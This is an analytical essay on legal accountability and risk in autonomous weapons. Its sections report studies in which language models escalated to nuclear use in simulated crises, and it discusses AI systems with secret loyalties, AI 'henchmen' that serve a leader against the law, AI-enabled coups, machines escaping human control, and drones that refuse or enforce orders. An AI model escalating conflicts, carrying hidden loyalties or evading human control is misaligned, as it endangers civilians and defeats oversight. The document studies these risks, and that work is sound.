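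Ohlin would be dissatisfied even if the court convicted the reckless lieutenant. National laws usually separate murder from less culpable killings such as manslaughter, but international law has no equivalent lesser offence. She would be convicted of the same offence as an officer who ordered an execution, and only the sentence could reflect the difference. Ohlin considers calling her an accomplice, but an accomplice needs a principal offender, and the robot can't be one unless it is a responsible agent. He prefers a new offence of recklessly committing an international crime, though he concedes that the states that control the Rome Statute are unlikely to consider substantial changes.

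If the lieutenant used a well-tested robot as instructed and an unknown fault made it fire, she isn't guilty of a war crime. Crootof expects such cases to count as accidents, with the victims bearing the loss. That seems the right outcome for the lieutenant but a poor one for the dead soldiers' families.

Heller (2023) is more optimistic about the people who program and activate these weapons, because they make their decisions in calmer moments, before the fighting starts. This should improve their decisions and leave less room for excuses. An officer who spent a week on a target profile can't plead that she had no time to think. But surrender happens after these decisions are made. The programmer doesn't know that a particular soldier has given up, which makes intent harder to prove.

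### When the state pays

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and must make reparation for breaches of the law of war, for example through compensation or an apology. This applies even if no court has found an individual guilty. The state also can't avoid responsibility by blaming the robot, because its own soldiers deployed it.

But there must still be a breach, and if the soldiers took every feasible precaution and the robot malfunctioned, the state may argue that it broke no rule. Even a clear wrong may lead only to a political settlement. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Heller notes that the crew ignored information from the ship's combat system that the aircraft was climbing. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

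Crootof wants compensation for victims to depend less on politics. In 2018, she supported making states strictly liable for harm by their autonomous weapons, so that victims wouldn't have to prove intent or carelessness. *War Torts* (Crootof 2022) proposes a wider system covering all weapons. A tort is a civil wrong that requires compensation. States would pay for civilian harm from lawful and unlawful acts of war, while courts would continue to try individuals for war crimes.

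The payments would also give armies a reason to prevent harm that nobody intends. Suppose better cameras cost $400,000 and would prevent three wrongful deaths, and the state would owe $200,000 for each death. Buying the cameras would save it $200,000. Criminal law gives no such incentive if nobody acted with intent. But a rich state could pay and carry on, so war torts couldn't replace criminal trials. The 2022 proposal concerns civilians, so it might not help the families of soldiers killed while surrendering. The strict liability for autonomous weapons that Crootof supported in 2018 would fit their case better.

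In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) discuss AI agents in general, including autonomous weapons. They argue that in civil cases a defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but not exactly how it would happen. A robot's unpredictability is then part of the risk its owner took, whereas in a war crimes trial it supports the claim that nobody intended the result. They consider it unsettled whether whoever deploys an AI agent should be strictly liable. For victims of war, the bigger obstacle is often getting into court, since many states, including the United States, bar most lawsuits over combat.

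### Reviewing the weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine in advance whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but Crootof considers the duty binding on all states as customary law.

Reviewers ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, whether people can aim it at a military target and limit its effects, and whether it would do severe and lasting damage to the environment. They also check whether a specific ban applies, such as the one on poison. Crootof calls this a low bar, and the autonomous weapons now in use have met it, partly because armies use them in predictable surroundings.

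For an autonomous weapon, the conditions of use matter at least as much as the design. Crootof suggests testing it in many simulated and real situations and approving it only for situations similar enough to those tested. This is easier for a weapon in outer space, where little changes, than for a ground robot that might move from a desert to a city. Reviewers need about 300 realistic trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a robot shoots at surrendering soldiers in fewer than 1 in 100 encounters.

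Learning in the field can make those results obsolete. As remedies, Crootof lists short deployments, regular evaluations and resets, or a ban on in-field learning for choosing and attacking targets. Software updates raise the same problem. Lawyers still debate whether an updated, retrained or replaced model needs a new review, so The Cove proposes a rule for when the Australian military must repeat the review of an AI decision support system. It cites the US government's break with the AI company Anthropic in early 2026 as an example of a military's supplier changing while its doctrine was still developing.

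Heller draws on M. L. Cummings, who would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". People would choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers. This is a demanding and useful standard for planning, but it can't protect someone who surrenders after launch unless the weapon can recognise surrender.

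Reviewing a robot with one gun is manageable. For the command post, reviewers should test the drones, the target profiles and the coordinating program together, because the combination might fail even if each part passes alone. Outsiders will rarely know whether anyone has done this, since most states, according to Crootof, don't publicly acknowledge that they review new weapons.

### The same killing, twice

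In the first version of the case, five enemy soldiers enter the lane with rifles, then drop their weapons and raise their hands. The robot fires three seconds later and kills the soldiers. The lieutenant is watching, but needs four seconds to understand what is happening and reach the switch.

The lieutenant could foresee that someone might surrender. Investigators should first examine the robot's failure to recognise that someone had. If she was trained to expect the robot to stop firing when someone raised their hands, she has a good defence. If she knew that it wouldn't, she had good reason to set it to require her approval before each shot. If the robot had waited ten seconds before firing and she had left it on, a prosecutor could argue that she knowingly used it to kill people who had surrendered.

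In the second version, the officers at the command post extend their order to the troops guarding the enemy's radars. The program selects 300 of the troops' positions and sends the drones. The officers approved the region, the deadline and the type of target, but did not review the positions individually. At one position, five soldiers have raised a white flag. A drone kills them, and nobody at the post sees the flag until later.

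Suppose each position has a 1% chance of surrendering before its drone arrives, independently of the others, and the drones can't recognise surrender. On average, three positions will surrender, and the chance that at least one does is about 95%. For a single lane with the same risk, the chance is 1%. The officers could therefore foresee the killing of people who had surrendered much better than the lieutenant could, but they couldn't tell where it would happen.

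This makes their guilt uncertain. Under the Rome Statute, a person intends a consequence if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor could argue that a 95% chance is close enough to certainty. The defence would answer that the officers never knew that any particular soldier had surrendered. They might add that armies routinely launch attacks knowing that some civilians will probably die. But the law permits incidental civilian deaths that aren't excessive, and it has no similar allowance for targeting surrendered soldiers.

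| Who | What they decided | What they could foresee | When a prosecutor might charge them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | The lane, the time and the type of target | That someone in the lane might surrender | She saw the surrender and left the gun on, or used the robot because it would ignore surrender |
| Her company commander | To give the platoon the robot | Misuse, if anyone reported it | He should have known of her crime and failed to act |
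| Officers at the command post | The region, the deadline and the type of target | That some positions would probably surrender, but not which | They knew that the drones ignored surrender; the law on this is unsettled |
| Staff who wrote the target profile | Which signs marked a position as hostile | That the profile ignored white flags | They left out surrender so that the drones would kill people who gave up |
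| Engineers and reviewers of either system | The design and the approved conditions of use | Failures that appeared in tests | They hid a failure, knowing that it would lead to such killings |
| The robot or the program | Which people or positions to attack | Nothing, in the legal sense | Never |

Both machines would be weapons, and the states behind both attacks would face the same claim for reparation if there was a breach. But the lieutenant and the officers at the command post can meet different duties. The lieutenant can call out to the soldiers, stop the gun and send two of her soldiers to collect the prisoners, though she can't inspect the software. The officers can demand hundreds of trials, consult lawyers for days and reject a bad target profile. They can't accept a surrender at 300 places unless they have people or working video links there, so they should either have the drones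 hold fire on people until someone has looked, or send the drones only against the radars.

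## Heavy weapons and errors that repeat across a force

People often argue that central control of heavy weapons is more dangerous than autonomy in small units. The lieutenant's robot may kill somebody in one lane by mistake, but an error by the command post's program may bring down an apartment block, or happen again at hundreds of positions before anyone notices. This argument makes two claims, that each mistake does more harm and that the mistakes are no longer independent, and either can be true without the other.

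In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 CNAS report, Paul Scharre defines an autonomous weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do before anyone corrects a failure. This depends on the weapon's explosive power, ammunition, range and speed. A bomber with 40,000 pounds of ordnance has far more damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous. Scharre also wants armies to add up the damage potential of all weapons of the same type in operation, because a software flaw in one is probably in the others too.

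### More harm per mistake

Suppose robots and missile command posts both make the wrong decision 1% of the time, and that a robot's wrong shot kills one person while a wrong missile strike kills fifty. In 1,000 decisions each, the robots would kill 10 people by mistake on average and the missiles 500. But armies fire far fewer heavy missiles than bullets. If a command post fires only 20 missiles, it would make 0.2 mistakes on average and kill 10 people, as many as the robots would in 1,000 decisions. There is an 82% chance that none of the 20 strikes is wrong, but each wrong strike kills fifty people at once.

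A bigger warhead therefore doesn't always increase the average harm, especially since staff can check 20 targets more carefully than 1,000. The stronger objection to heavy weapons is that the rare bad outcome does so much harm. With nuclear weapons, that harm could be unacceptable however low the average is.

Small weapons have physical limits. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that a machine that escapes human control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance. They compare a single rogue machine to an industrial accident. The comparison seems right for one robot with a few hundred rounds, but it doesn't seem to hold when a thousand robots have the same fault.

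### Mistakes that happen together

Now suppose there are 1,000 decisions to engage a target, each with a 1% chance of error. A thousand is a realistic number for a large air campaign. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report by NOTUS, mentions accounts that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war against Iran.

If the errors are independent, the average is 10 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is about 3. An army would see 20 or more errors on only about one in 300 such days.

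Suppose instead that the machines' only errors come from a shared fault, which is present 1% of the time and makes every decision wrong when it is. The average is still 10 errors, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000.

Most real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *n* be the number of decisions, *p* the chance that any one of them is wrong, and *r* the correlation between any two. If *r* is 0, an error in one decision says nothing about the other. If *r* is 1, both are always right or always wrong together. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

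n p (1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent errors, here 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9. The part in brackets accounts for correlation between pairs of decisions. A thousand decisions make 499,500 pairs, so even a weak correlation within each pair has a large total effect. With *r* = 0.1, the variance is 9.9 × 100.9, or about 999, and the standard deviation is about 32. Even *r* = 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation, from about 3 to about 10.

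The correlation alone doesn't determine how likely a very bad day is. The last column of the table's middle row therefore assumes a standard model (the beta-binomial) in which the error rate varies from day to day.

| Correlation *r* | Average errors | Standard deviation | Chance of a bad day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3 | 20 or more: about 1 in 300 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 100 or more: about 1 in 40 |
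| 1 (one shared fault) | 10 | 99 | All 1,000: 1 in 100 |

These three forces are not equally safe, even though their averages are the same. A government that accepts an apology for ten mistaken strikes may conclude that a thousand in one morning are a deliberate attack.

A shared fault is easier to notice than scattered errors. If an officer sees that the first 20 strikes have all gone wrong and stops the rest, a 1% chance of 20 errors gives an average of only 0.2. Independent errors would still average 10, because an occasional error gives nobody a reason to stop. If the post launches everything at once, however, the officer can't stop the remaining strikes after seeing the first ones fail. Whether a shared fault is worse than scattered errors therefore depends on how many decisions the machines make before someone can react.

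A fault that affected every decision would show up in the first test. Faults that survive testing usually depend on a condition the testers left out. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. Each plane had its own pilot, but all eight ran the same software, and their onboard computers shut down when they crossed the international date line. The air force nearly lost the aircraft.

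For the same reason, the formula gives the same result for 1,000 robots running the same model, each under its own lieutenant, as for 1,000 drones under one command post. Each lieutenant can switch off her robot, but perhaps only after its first mistake.

A command post can also cause machines with different software to make the same error by giving them the same wrong information. NOTUS reports that the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran after reportedly outdated data labelled it a military facility. Any drone or human pilot relying on that data would have gone to the same building.

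### How similar are the errors of AI models?

Nobody has published a value of *r* for weapons in combat. The nearest measurements come from language models that answer quiz questions. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that errors had a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same small model and about 0.40 between different models. They divide the size of a group by the factor in the square brackets above to estimate how many independent forecasters it is equivalent to. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Markets of forty copies were no more accurate than markets of five.

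Mixing models from several makers should therefore help, but maybe less than an army would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

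*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that two models may fail together because a question is hard, not because they depend on each other. This distinction matters for explaining the correlation, but it matters much less for an army, because if fog or a good decoy fools every drone, the strikes go wrong together either way.

The more serious problem with applying these figures to weapons is that the models all answered the same questions. Two drones over different roads usually see different things, so their errors are probably less correlated. The quiz results are most relevant when many machines face the same trick. If weapons behaved like the quiz models, the standard deviation for 1,000 decisions would be about 82 with identical models and about 63 with different ones, a reduction of only about a quarter.

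### False alarms and automatic retaliation

A single false warning could trigger a nuclear strike. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that this was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds.

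The Petrov case is better evidence for independent checks than for the claim it is often used to support, that a human must make such decisions. The five reports came from one satellite system with one fault, so they amounted to roughly one piece of evidence. Petrov did use knowledge that the warning system lacked, about how an American attack would probably look. But another officer might have believed the screen, and engineers could have programmed a machine to wait for confirmation from a different kind of sensor.

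The Soviet Union later built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand. According to former Soviet officers and engineers, the leadership could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the military leadership, a small crew in a bunker received the authority to fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

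Perimeter's defenders argued that it made war less likely, because a leader confident that retaliation would follow even after his own death has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the sensors and the crew not being wrong at the same time, and the crew might know little beyond the sensor readings.

Automated systems on opposing sides could also trigger each other's attacks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre compared such a "flash war" to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another faster than people can intervene. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when a price moves too fast, but battlefields have none, as Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018). An army can build a circuit breaker into its own machines, but it can't make the enemy do the same.

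### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how language models behave in invented crises by having them run imaginary nations. Most models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate simulation. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to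 all-out nuclear war. An accident rule sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one, and only the side whose move was replaced learned it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a model at least threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear move into all-out war. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

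Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour greatly. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with one, it used them every time and won 75% of the games. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was with them. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

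The rates of nuclear use are weaker evidence of what a model would do in a real crisis. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Payne also gave one of the leaders a taste for risk and dramatic gestures. There were only 21 games, and no humans played under the same rules for comparison.

A different design produced much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise a state in 151 scenarios. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but the models recommended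 nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

The models were also inconsistent from run to run. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This makes the copies' errors less correlated, but a president who asks once gets only one of those answers and can't tell whether another run would give a different one. Jensen and colleagues didn't collect answers from human experts, and their single multiple-choice questions leave out negotiation and requests for more information.

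One experiment suggests that if an army gave every copy of an AI adviser the same language setting, that setting could shift all their recommendations in the same direction without anyone intending it. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise a fictional nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. When that power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 12 of 30 English runs and in none of 30 Japanese runs. Several other models launched nearly every time in every language. Touchent designed the game so that launching guaranteed victory, and the instructions mentioned no moral considerations, so these results are not estimates of real launch rates.

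*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) argues that such experiments can generate and test ideas but can't replace history, theory or studies of people. None of the models in these studies controlled a weapon. The results are a good reason to test any AI adviser repeatedly and under time pressure, but they don't show that a government using one would go to nuclear war.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

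In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count similar statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. These are political commitments, and no inspectors check whether states keep them.

US law has moved in the same direction. In the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action. This is weaker than the ban that members of both parties had proposed in 2023. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included in its defence bill a ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear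 weapon".

The ban was not law when the year's debate began to stall. A Senate vote to open debate on the bill failed on 14 July, and the House passed its own version on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

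The committee's ban would leave AI a large role before the final decision. Liang notes that it doesn't cover AI that helps choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned. Its wording also doesn't seem to cover warning systems. The Soviet satellites that raised a false alarm in 1983 couldn't launch anything, so a similar Soviet rule would not have prevented the alarm. Perimeter might even satisfy a promise of human control, since a human crew had to fire the rockets.

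The promises are still worth having because they rule out the simplest and most dangerous arrangement, in which a machine launches on its own judgement. A stronger commitment would also require that an attack be independently confirmed and that the president be told which evidence came from the same sensors or software.

### The case for central control

Most people already prefer central control for the heaviest weapons. Suppose 100 local commanders could each launch a nuclear missile, and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of doing so wrongly. If their errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful launch in a year would be about 9.5%. A single central authority would be safer if its chance was lower than 9.5%. The United States began fitting electronic locks to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, partly so that local forces could not use them without a code from higher command.

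The original argument conflates the weapon's power with where people decide to use it. Replacing a heavy weapon with a lighter one reduces the harm from a mistake, whether headquarters or a platoon controls it. But moving control of a heavy weapon from headquarters to a platoon could easily make things worse.

A headquarters can also prevent some friendly fire because it can combine reports from many units. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 lacked the wider picture of the airspace that a central post might have given them. But an error in the shared picture will mislead every unit that relies on it.

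Another advantage is restraint, because one post can order every drone to stop when a ceasefire begins or a refugee convoy appears. Scharre argues that a person who can't prevent the first failure can still limit the damage by halting the system. A command post can send one signal to 1,000 robots much faster than its staff can reach 1,000 lieutenants, as long as the enemy hasn't jammed the link or learned to send the signal itself. Commanders can misuse the same power to start attacks, which is partly a political problem.

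Central records also make faults easier to detect. Suppose a software update raises the robots' error rate from 1% to 5%. A lieutenant whose robot has 20 engagements would expect one error instead of 0.2. She might see one error even with a sound robot, so she couldn't conclude much from it. Staff who collect reports on 1,000 engagements would see about 50 errors instead of about 10, which would be hard to miss. They could do this monitoring without any power to fire the robots' weapons. The Senate committee's bill includes a national version of these records, a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

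### When there is no time to ask

Missile defence is the hardest case for requiring a person to approve every engagement. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, on Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. He said it "has an autonomous element", a space-based interceptor that he hoped could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. The system would have to detect the launch, calculate a course and reach the missile in that time, leaving a person almost no time to approve or stop the shot.

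Letting a machine fire in such cases seems reasonable if people decide beforehand when to switch it on and what it may shoot at. Wasting an interceptor is usually a much smaller mistake than firing a missile at a city. A mistaken launch could still be serious if the interceptor destroyed another country's peaceful space rocket, or if one sensor fault caused dozens of launches.

The lack of time justifies automatic interception but not automatic retaliation. An interceptor is useless once the missile has gone past, but a country with missiles on submarines can spend hours checking whether the attack was real before it retaliates.

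### Limiting the worst day

Suppose a faulty update makes an army's robots fire at anyone carrying a long object. In one day, 1,000 of them each kill two people before their lieutenants stop them. The army has killed 2,000 people by mistake, with small weapons and no central controller. If a command post launched 300 drones with the same fault all together, and each killed three people, 900 people would die. If it launched 20 and checked the results before launching the rest, 60 would die.

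The army could do the same with its robots. If it installed the update on 20 of them and waited a day, 40 people would die instead of 2,000. If it divided the robots equally among four programs and only one had the fault, 500 would die. Variety costs more in training and spare parts, and the quiz results suggest that separately built programs may still share some errors. Staged updates are cheaper, but when an update fixes an urgent problem, they leave most of the force exposed for longer.

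An army could also build in a circuit breaker that makes all machines with the same software hold fire after a set number of engagements, until a person has looked at the results. An enemy who learned the number could send enough decoys to trigger the pause. That risk may be acceptable for robots guarding lanes in a village, where soldiers can take over, but would be much less so for a missile shield during an attack.

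## Refusing unlawful orders and the concentration of armed power

Machines can also kill thousands of people when their software works correctly, if someone orders them to. Human soldiers have a legal duty to refuse some orders, and refusals have occasionally saved people from a massacre or helped defeat a leader who turned the army on the public. An army of obedient machines might remove this protection. In 2026, a dispute about what a military's AI may refuse to do reached the US courts.

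### The duty to refuse

Soldiers must obey lawful orders and can go to prison if they don't. But they must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that is plainly illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, a soldier charged with a war crime can't use such an order as a defence. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

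The duty to refuse unlawful orders is narrow. Soldiers have to carry out an attack even if they think it is foolish. If they suspect it is illegal, for reasons a lawyer would need to explain, they may refuse, but they risk conviction if a court decides the order was lawful.

The duty to refuse an unlawful order applies whatever the rank of the person giving it. In a 2024 dissent, US Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president ordering SEAL Team Six, a navy special forces unit, to assassinate a political rival. Commentators in Lawfare, an American legal publication, pointed out that the unit's members would have to refuse even if the president was immune from prosecution.

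The best-known American case is My Lai, a Vietnamese village where soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley killed between 175 and 500 people, mostly old men, women and children, on 16 March 1968. *Military AI* (Probasco and Jang, 2025) describes how Hugh Thompson, an army helicopter pilot, landed several times to help the villagers and argued face to face with Calley, who told him to mind his own business. Thompson then went to fetch people from a bunker himself, and told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on him or the villagers. Calley later said he had been following orders, but a court martial convicted him of murder.

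Thompson saved lives, but he belonged to a different unit and nobody had ordered him to kill anyone, so he was intervening in a crime more than refusing an order. Some of Calley's own soldiers did refuse to shoot, but the killing continued because others obeyed.

### Leaders who needed an army

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Their opponents, led by Boris Yeltsin, gathered in the Russian parliament building. The plotters planned to storm it, but officers of the Alpha Group, the KGB's special forces unit, refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. The refusal was only one reason the coup failed, since the plotters were also indecisive and large crowds had surrounded the building.

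In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army into Beijing to enforce martial law against protesters, but his refusal did not stop the crackdown. The authorities replaced him, and a military court sentenced him to five years in prison. His troops entered the city under other officers, and in early June the army killed hundreds of people, possibly many more.

Disobedient soldiers don't always protect the public. In Chile in 1973, the armed forces overthrew an elected president and set up a dictatorship. An army that always obeyed the elected government would not have staged that coup.

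### Ten million drones

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that autocrats can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders allow. Fully autonomous weapons could remove that limit. He also worries that a democratic government could use a drone army against its own citizens if only a few people had their "fingers on the button". In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he gives the example of "an army of 10 million drones all coordinated by one person". He doesn't rule out building such a fleet, since a democracy's enemies might have one, but he wants people to settle first who controls it and "who can say no".

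Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a similar argument in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. They describe three dangers: a leader could deploy AI systems loyal only to that leader, someone could build a secret loyalty into systems others trust, and a small group could gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI. A secret loyalty would be especially hard to guard against in military robots. Ten thousand lieutenants might each believe they controlled their own robot until all the robots began to obey someone else.

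The number of people a leader must persuade depends on how many machines each person controls. If one operator covers four gun turrets, as some in Ukraine do, 10 million machines need 2.5 million operators. At 200 drones per person, as in the Chinese test, they need 50,000, and Amodei's example needs only one. His argument is about how few operators are needed, so it applies to remotely controlled weapons as well as autonomous ones, though autonomy allows for the fewest.

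### How reliably people refuse

The argument assumes that enough soldiers would refuse a sufficiently bad order, but the record is mixed. In October 1956, an Israeli border police battalion received orders to shoot Arab villagers who broke a new curfew, although many were at work in the fields and hadn't heard about it. At Kafr Qasim, one platoon killed nearly fifty people as they came home. Officers in neighbouring villages had the same orders, but most let people pass.

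Psychologists have found similar variation in obedience. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, 26 of 40 men followed an experimenter's instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level. In a later version, two actors posing as fellow participants refused partway through, and only 4 of 40 people continued to the end. Participants didn't face a court martial for stopping, so these rates don't apply to soldiers, but the experiments suggest that one person's refusal makes others more likely to refuse.

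Soldiers who only sometimes refuse unlawful orders can still protect a country. Suppose a leader orders 100 army units to fire on crowds in 100 towns and needs at least 90 of them to obey. If each unit has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that at least 90 obey is about 0.6%. Real units influence one another, so the chance could be much higher or lower. A leader can also choose the most loyal troops, and a massacre in one village needs only a few dozen willing people. Refusal is therefore a better safeguard against nationwide repression than against a single massacre like the one at My Lai.

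However, a takeover may need fewer people than an occupation. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside. A leader with a small force of obedient machines in the capital might not need to replace most of the human army.

### What obedient machines would still need

Today's robots depend heavily on people. The Ukrainian robot that held an intersection for weeks needed maintenance and reloading so often that its technicians could have disarmed it within about two days by refusing to service it. Drones that explode on their targets are a greater worry, because they can be stored in a launch box and need no one after takeoff.

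A dictator also needs police, officials and a working economy. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, regard the varied loyalties of these workers as an important safeguard against tyranny, and think that AI could weaken it in offices as well as in the army. They give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but might have nobody to sue if the warden is an AI, because an AI isn't a legal person.

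The term "AI henchmen" refers to AI systems that are loyal to their boss and treat the law only as a risk to that boss. A human official may refuse an illegal order for fear of prison, while an AI henchman would carry it out whenever its boss seemed likely to get away with it. The boss would still be liable, as a commander is for ordering a robot to kill prisoners, but leaders who succeed in taking over a country seldom stand trial.

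However, developers already train AI systems to refuse some requests, so these systems need not become henchmen. Amodei's argument is therefore strongest for a large force of expendable drones that will attack whatever the few people controlling them choose.

### If a machine can say no

A machine that can't refuse orders will carry out criminal ones, but a machine that can refuse is not fully under human control and may refuse an order it should obey. Grimal and Pollard ask, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, whether an AI with a physical body should refuse an order that appears manifestly unlawful, or even one that only seems unethical.

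The dilemma is smaller if a machine may decline to attack but must obey every order to stop, return or switch off, because commanders could still make it stop shooting. This gives the machine less freedom than Thompson took. Probasco and Jang imagine a drone above a future My Lai and describe three possible roles for it. As a tool, it would only send pictures. As a coach, it could urge the soldiers to stop, and perhaps report them if they didn't. As an enforcer, it would threaten to shoot them. An enforcer might prevent a massacre, but if it mistook a lawful attack for a crime, it could kill soldiers who had done nothing wrong.

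If an interceptor wrongly refuses to fire at a missile heading for a city, people may die. Most refusals would also be mistaken unless the machine was extremely accurate, because manifestly unlawful orders are rare. Suppose they make up 1 in 10,000 orders, and a machine refuses 99% of them and 1% of lawful orders. In 10,000 orders, it would refuse about one unlawful order and 100 lawful ones. Commanders would soon assume that every refusal was a mistake and ask for a way to override the machine.

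### Ways to build in refusal

One solution is for the machine to decline the order and report it to a human, who decides what to do. With the numbers above, a lawyer who spent five minutes on each refusal could review all 101 in about eight and a half hours. That is fast enough for planned attacks but not for missile defence. Reports that go only to the next commander could be suppressed, much as the US Army tried to cover up the My Lai massacre. An inspector or a legislative committee would be harder for a guilty commander to silence. If an enemy jams the link, the machine would have to hold fire or follow an instruction that somebody approved earlier.

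O'Keefe and colleagues propose **law-following AI**, which would serve its users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They would give AI agents legal duties and require governments to bar agents that don't reliably follow the law from certain jobs, much as a criminal record can keep a person out of the FBI. The agents would have duties without becoming legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines this idea by looking for existing legal analogues.

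Researchers disagree about whether a machine could follow the law well enough. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that this is harder than it looks, because rules differ in kind, words change meaning with context, and applying rules can require reasoning about the whole situation. O'Keefe and colleagues answer older doubts of this sort by pointing out that AI systems can now read and reason about ordinary legal texts without anyone translating them into code. They are probably right that reading the law is no longer the main obstacle.

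Getting the facts right may be harder. A leader who wants drones to attack a demonstration can label the marchers as armed rebels in the data the drones receive. A leader can also divide the crime among several programs, with one listing addresses, another planning routes and a third releasing drones at given coordinates. Each program might find nothing illegal in its own part. A law-following system would therefore need an independent way to check what it was attacking, and someone would have to make it responsible for the whole operation.

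A third approach is to require **authorisation by several people**, which can be both safer and more dependable than relying on one. American missile officers already work in pairs so that neither can launch alone, although they check only that an order is genuine and don't judge whether it is wise. Suppose five people hold keys to a drone fleet, any three can release it, and each decides independently. If each has a 20% chance of agreeing to a criminal attack, the chance that at least three agree is about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of agreeing to a necessary attack, the chance that at least three agree is about 99%.

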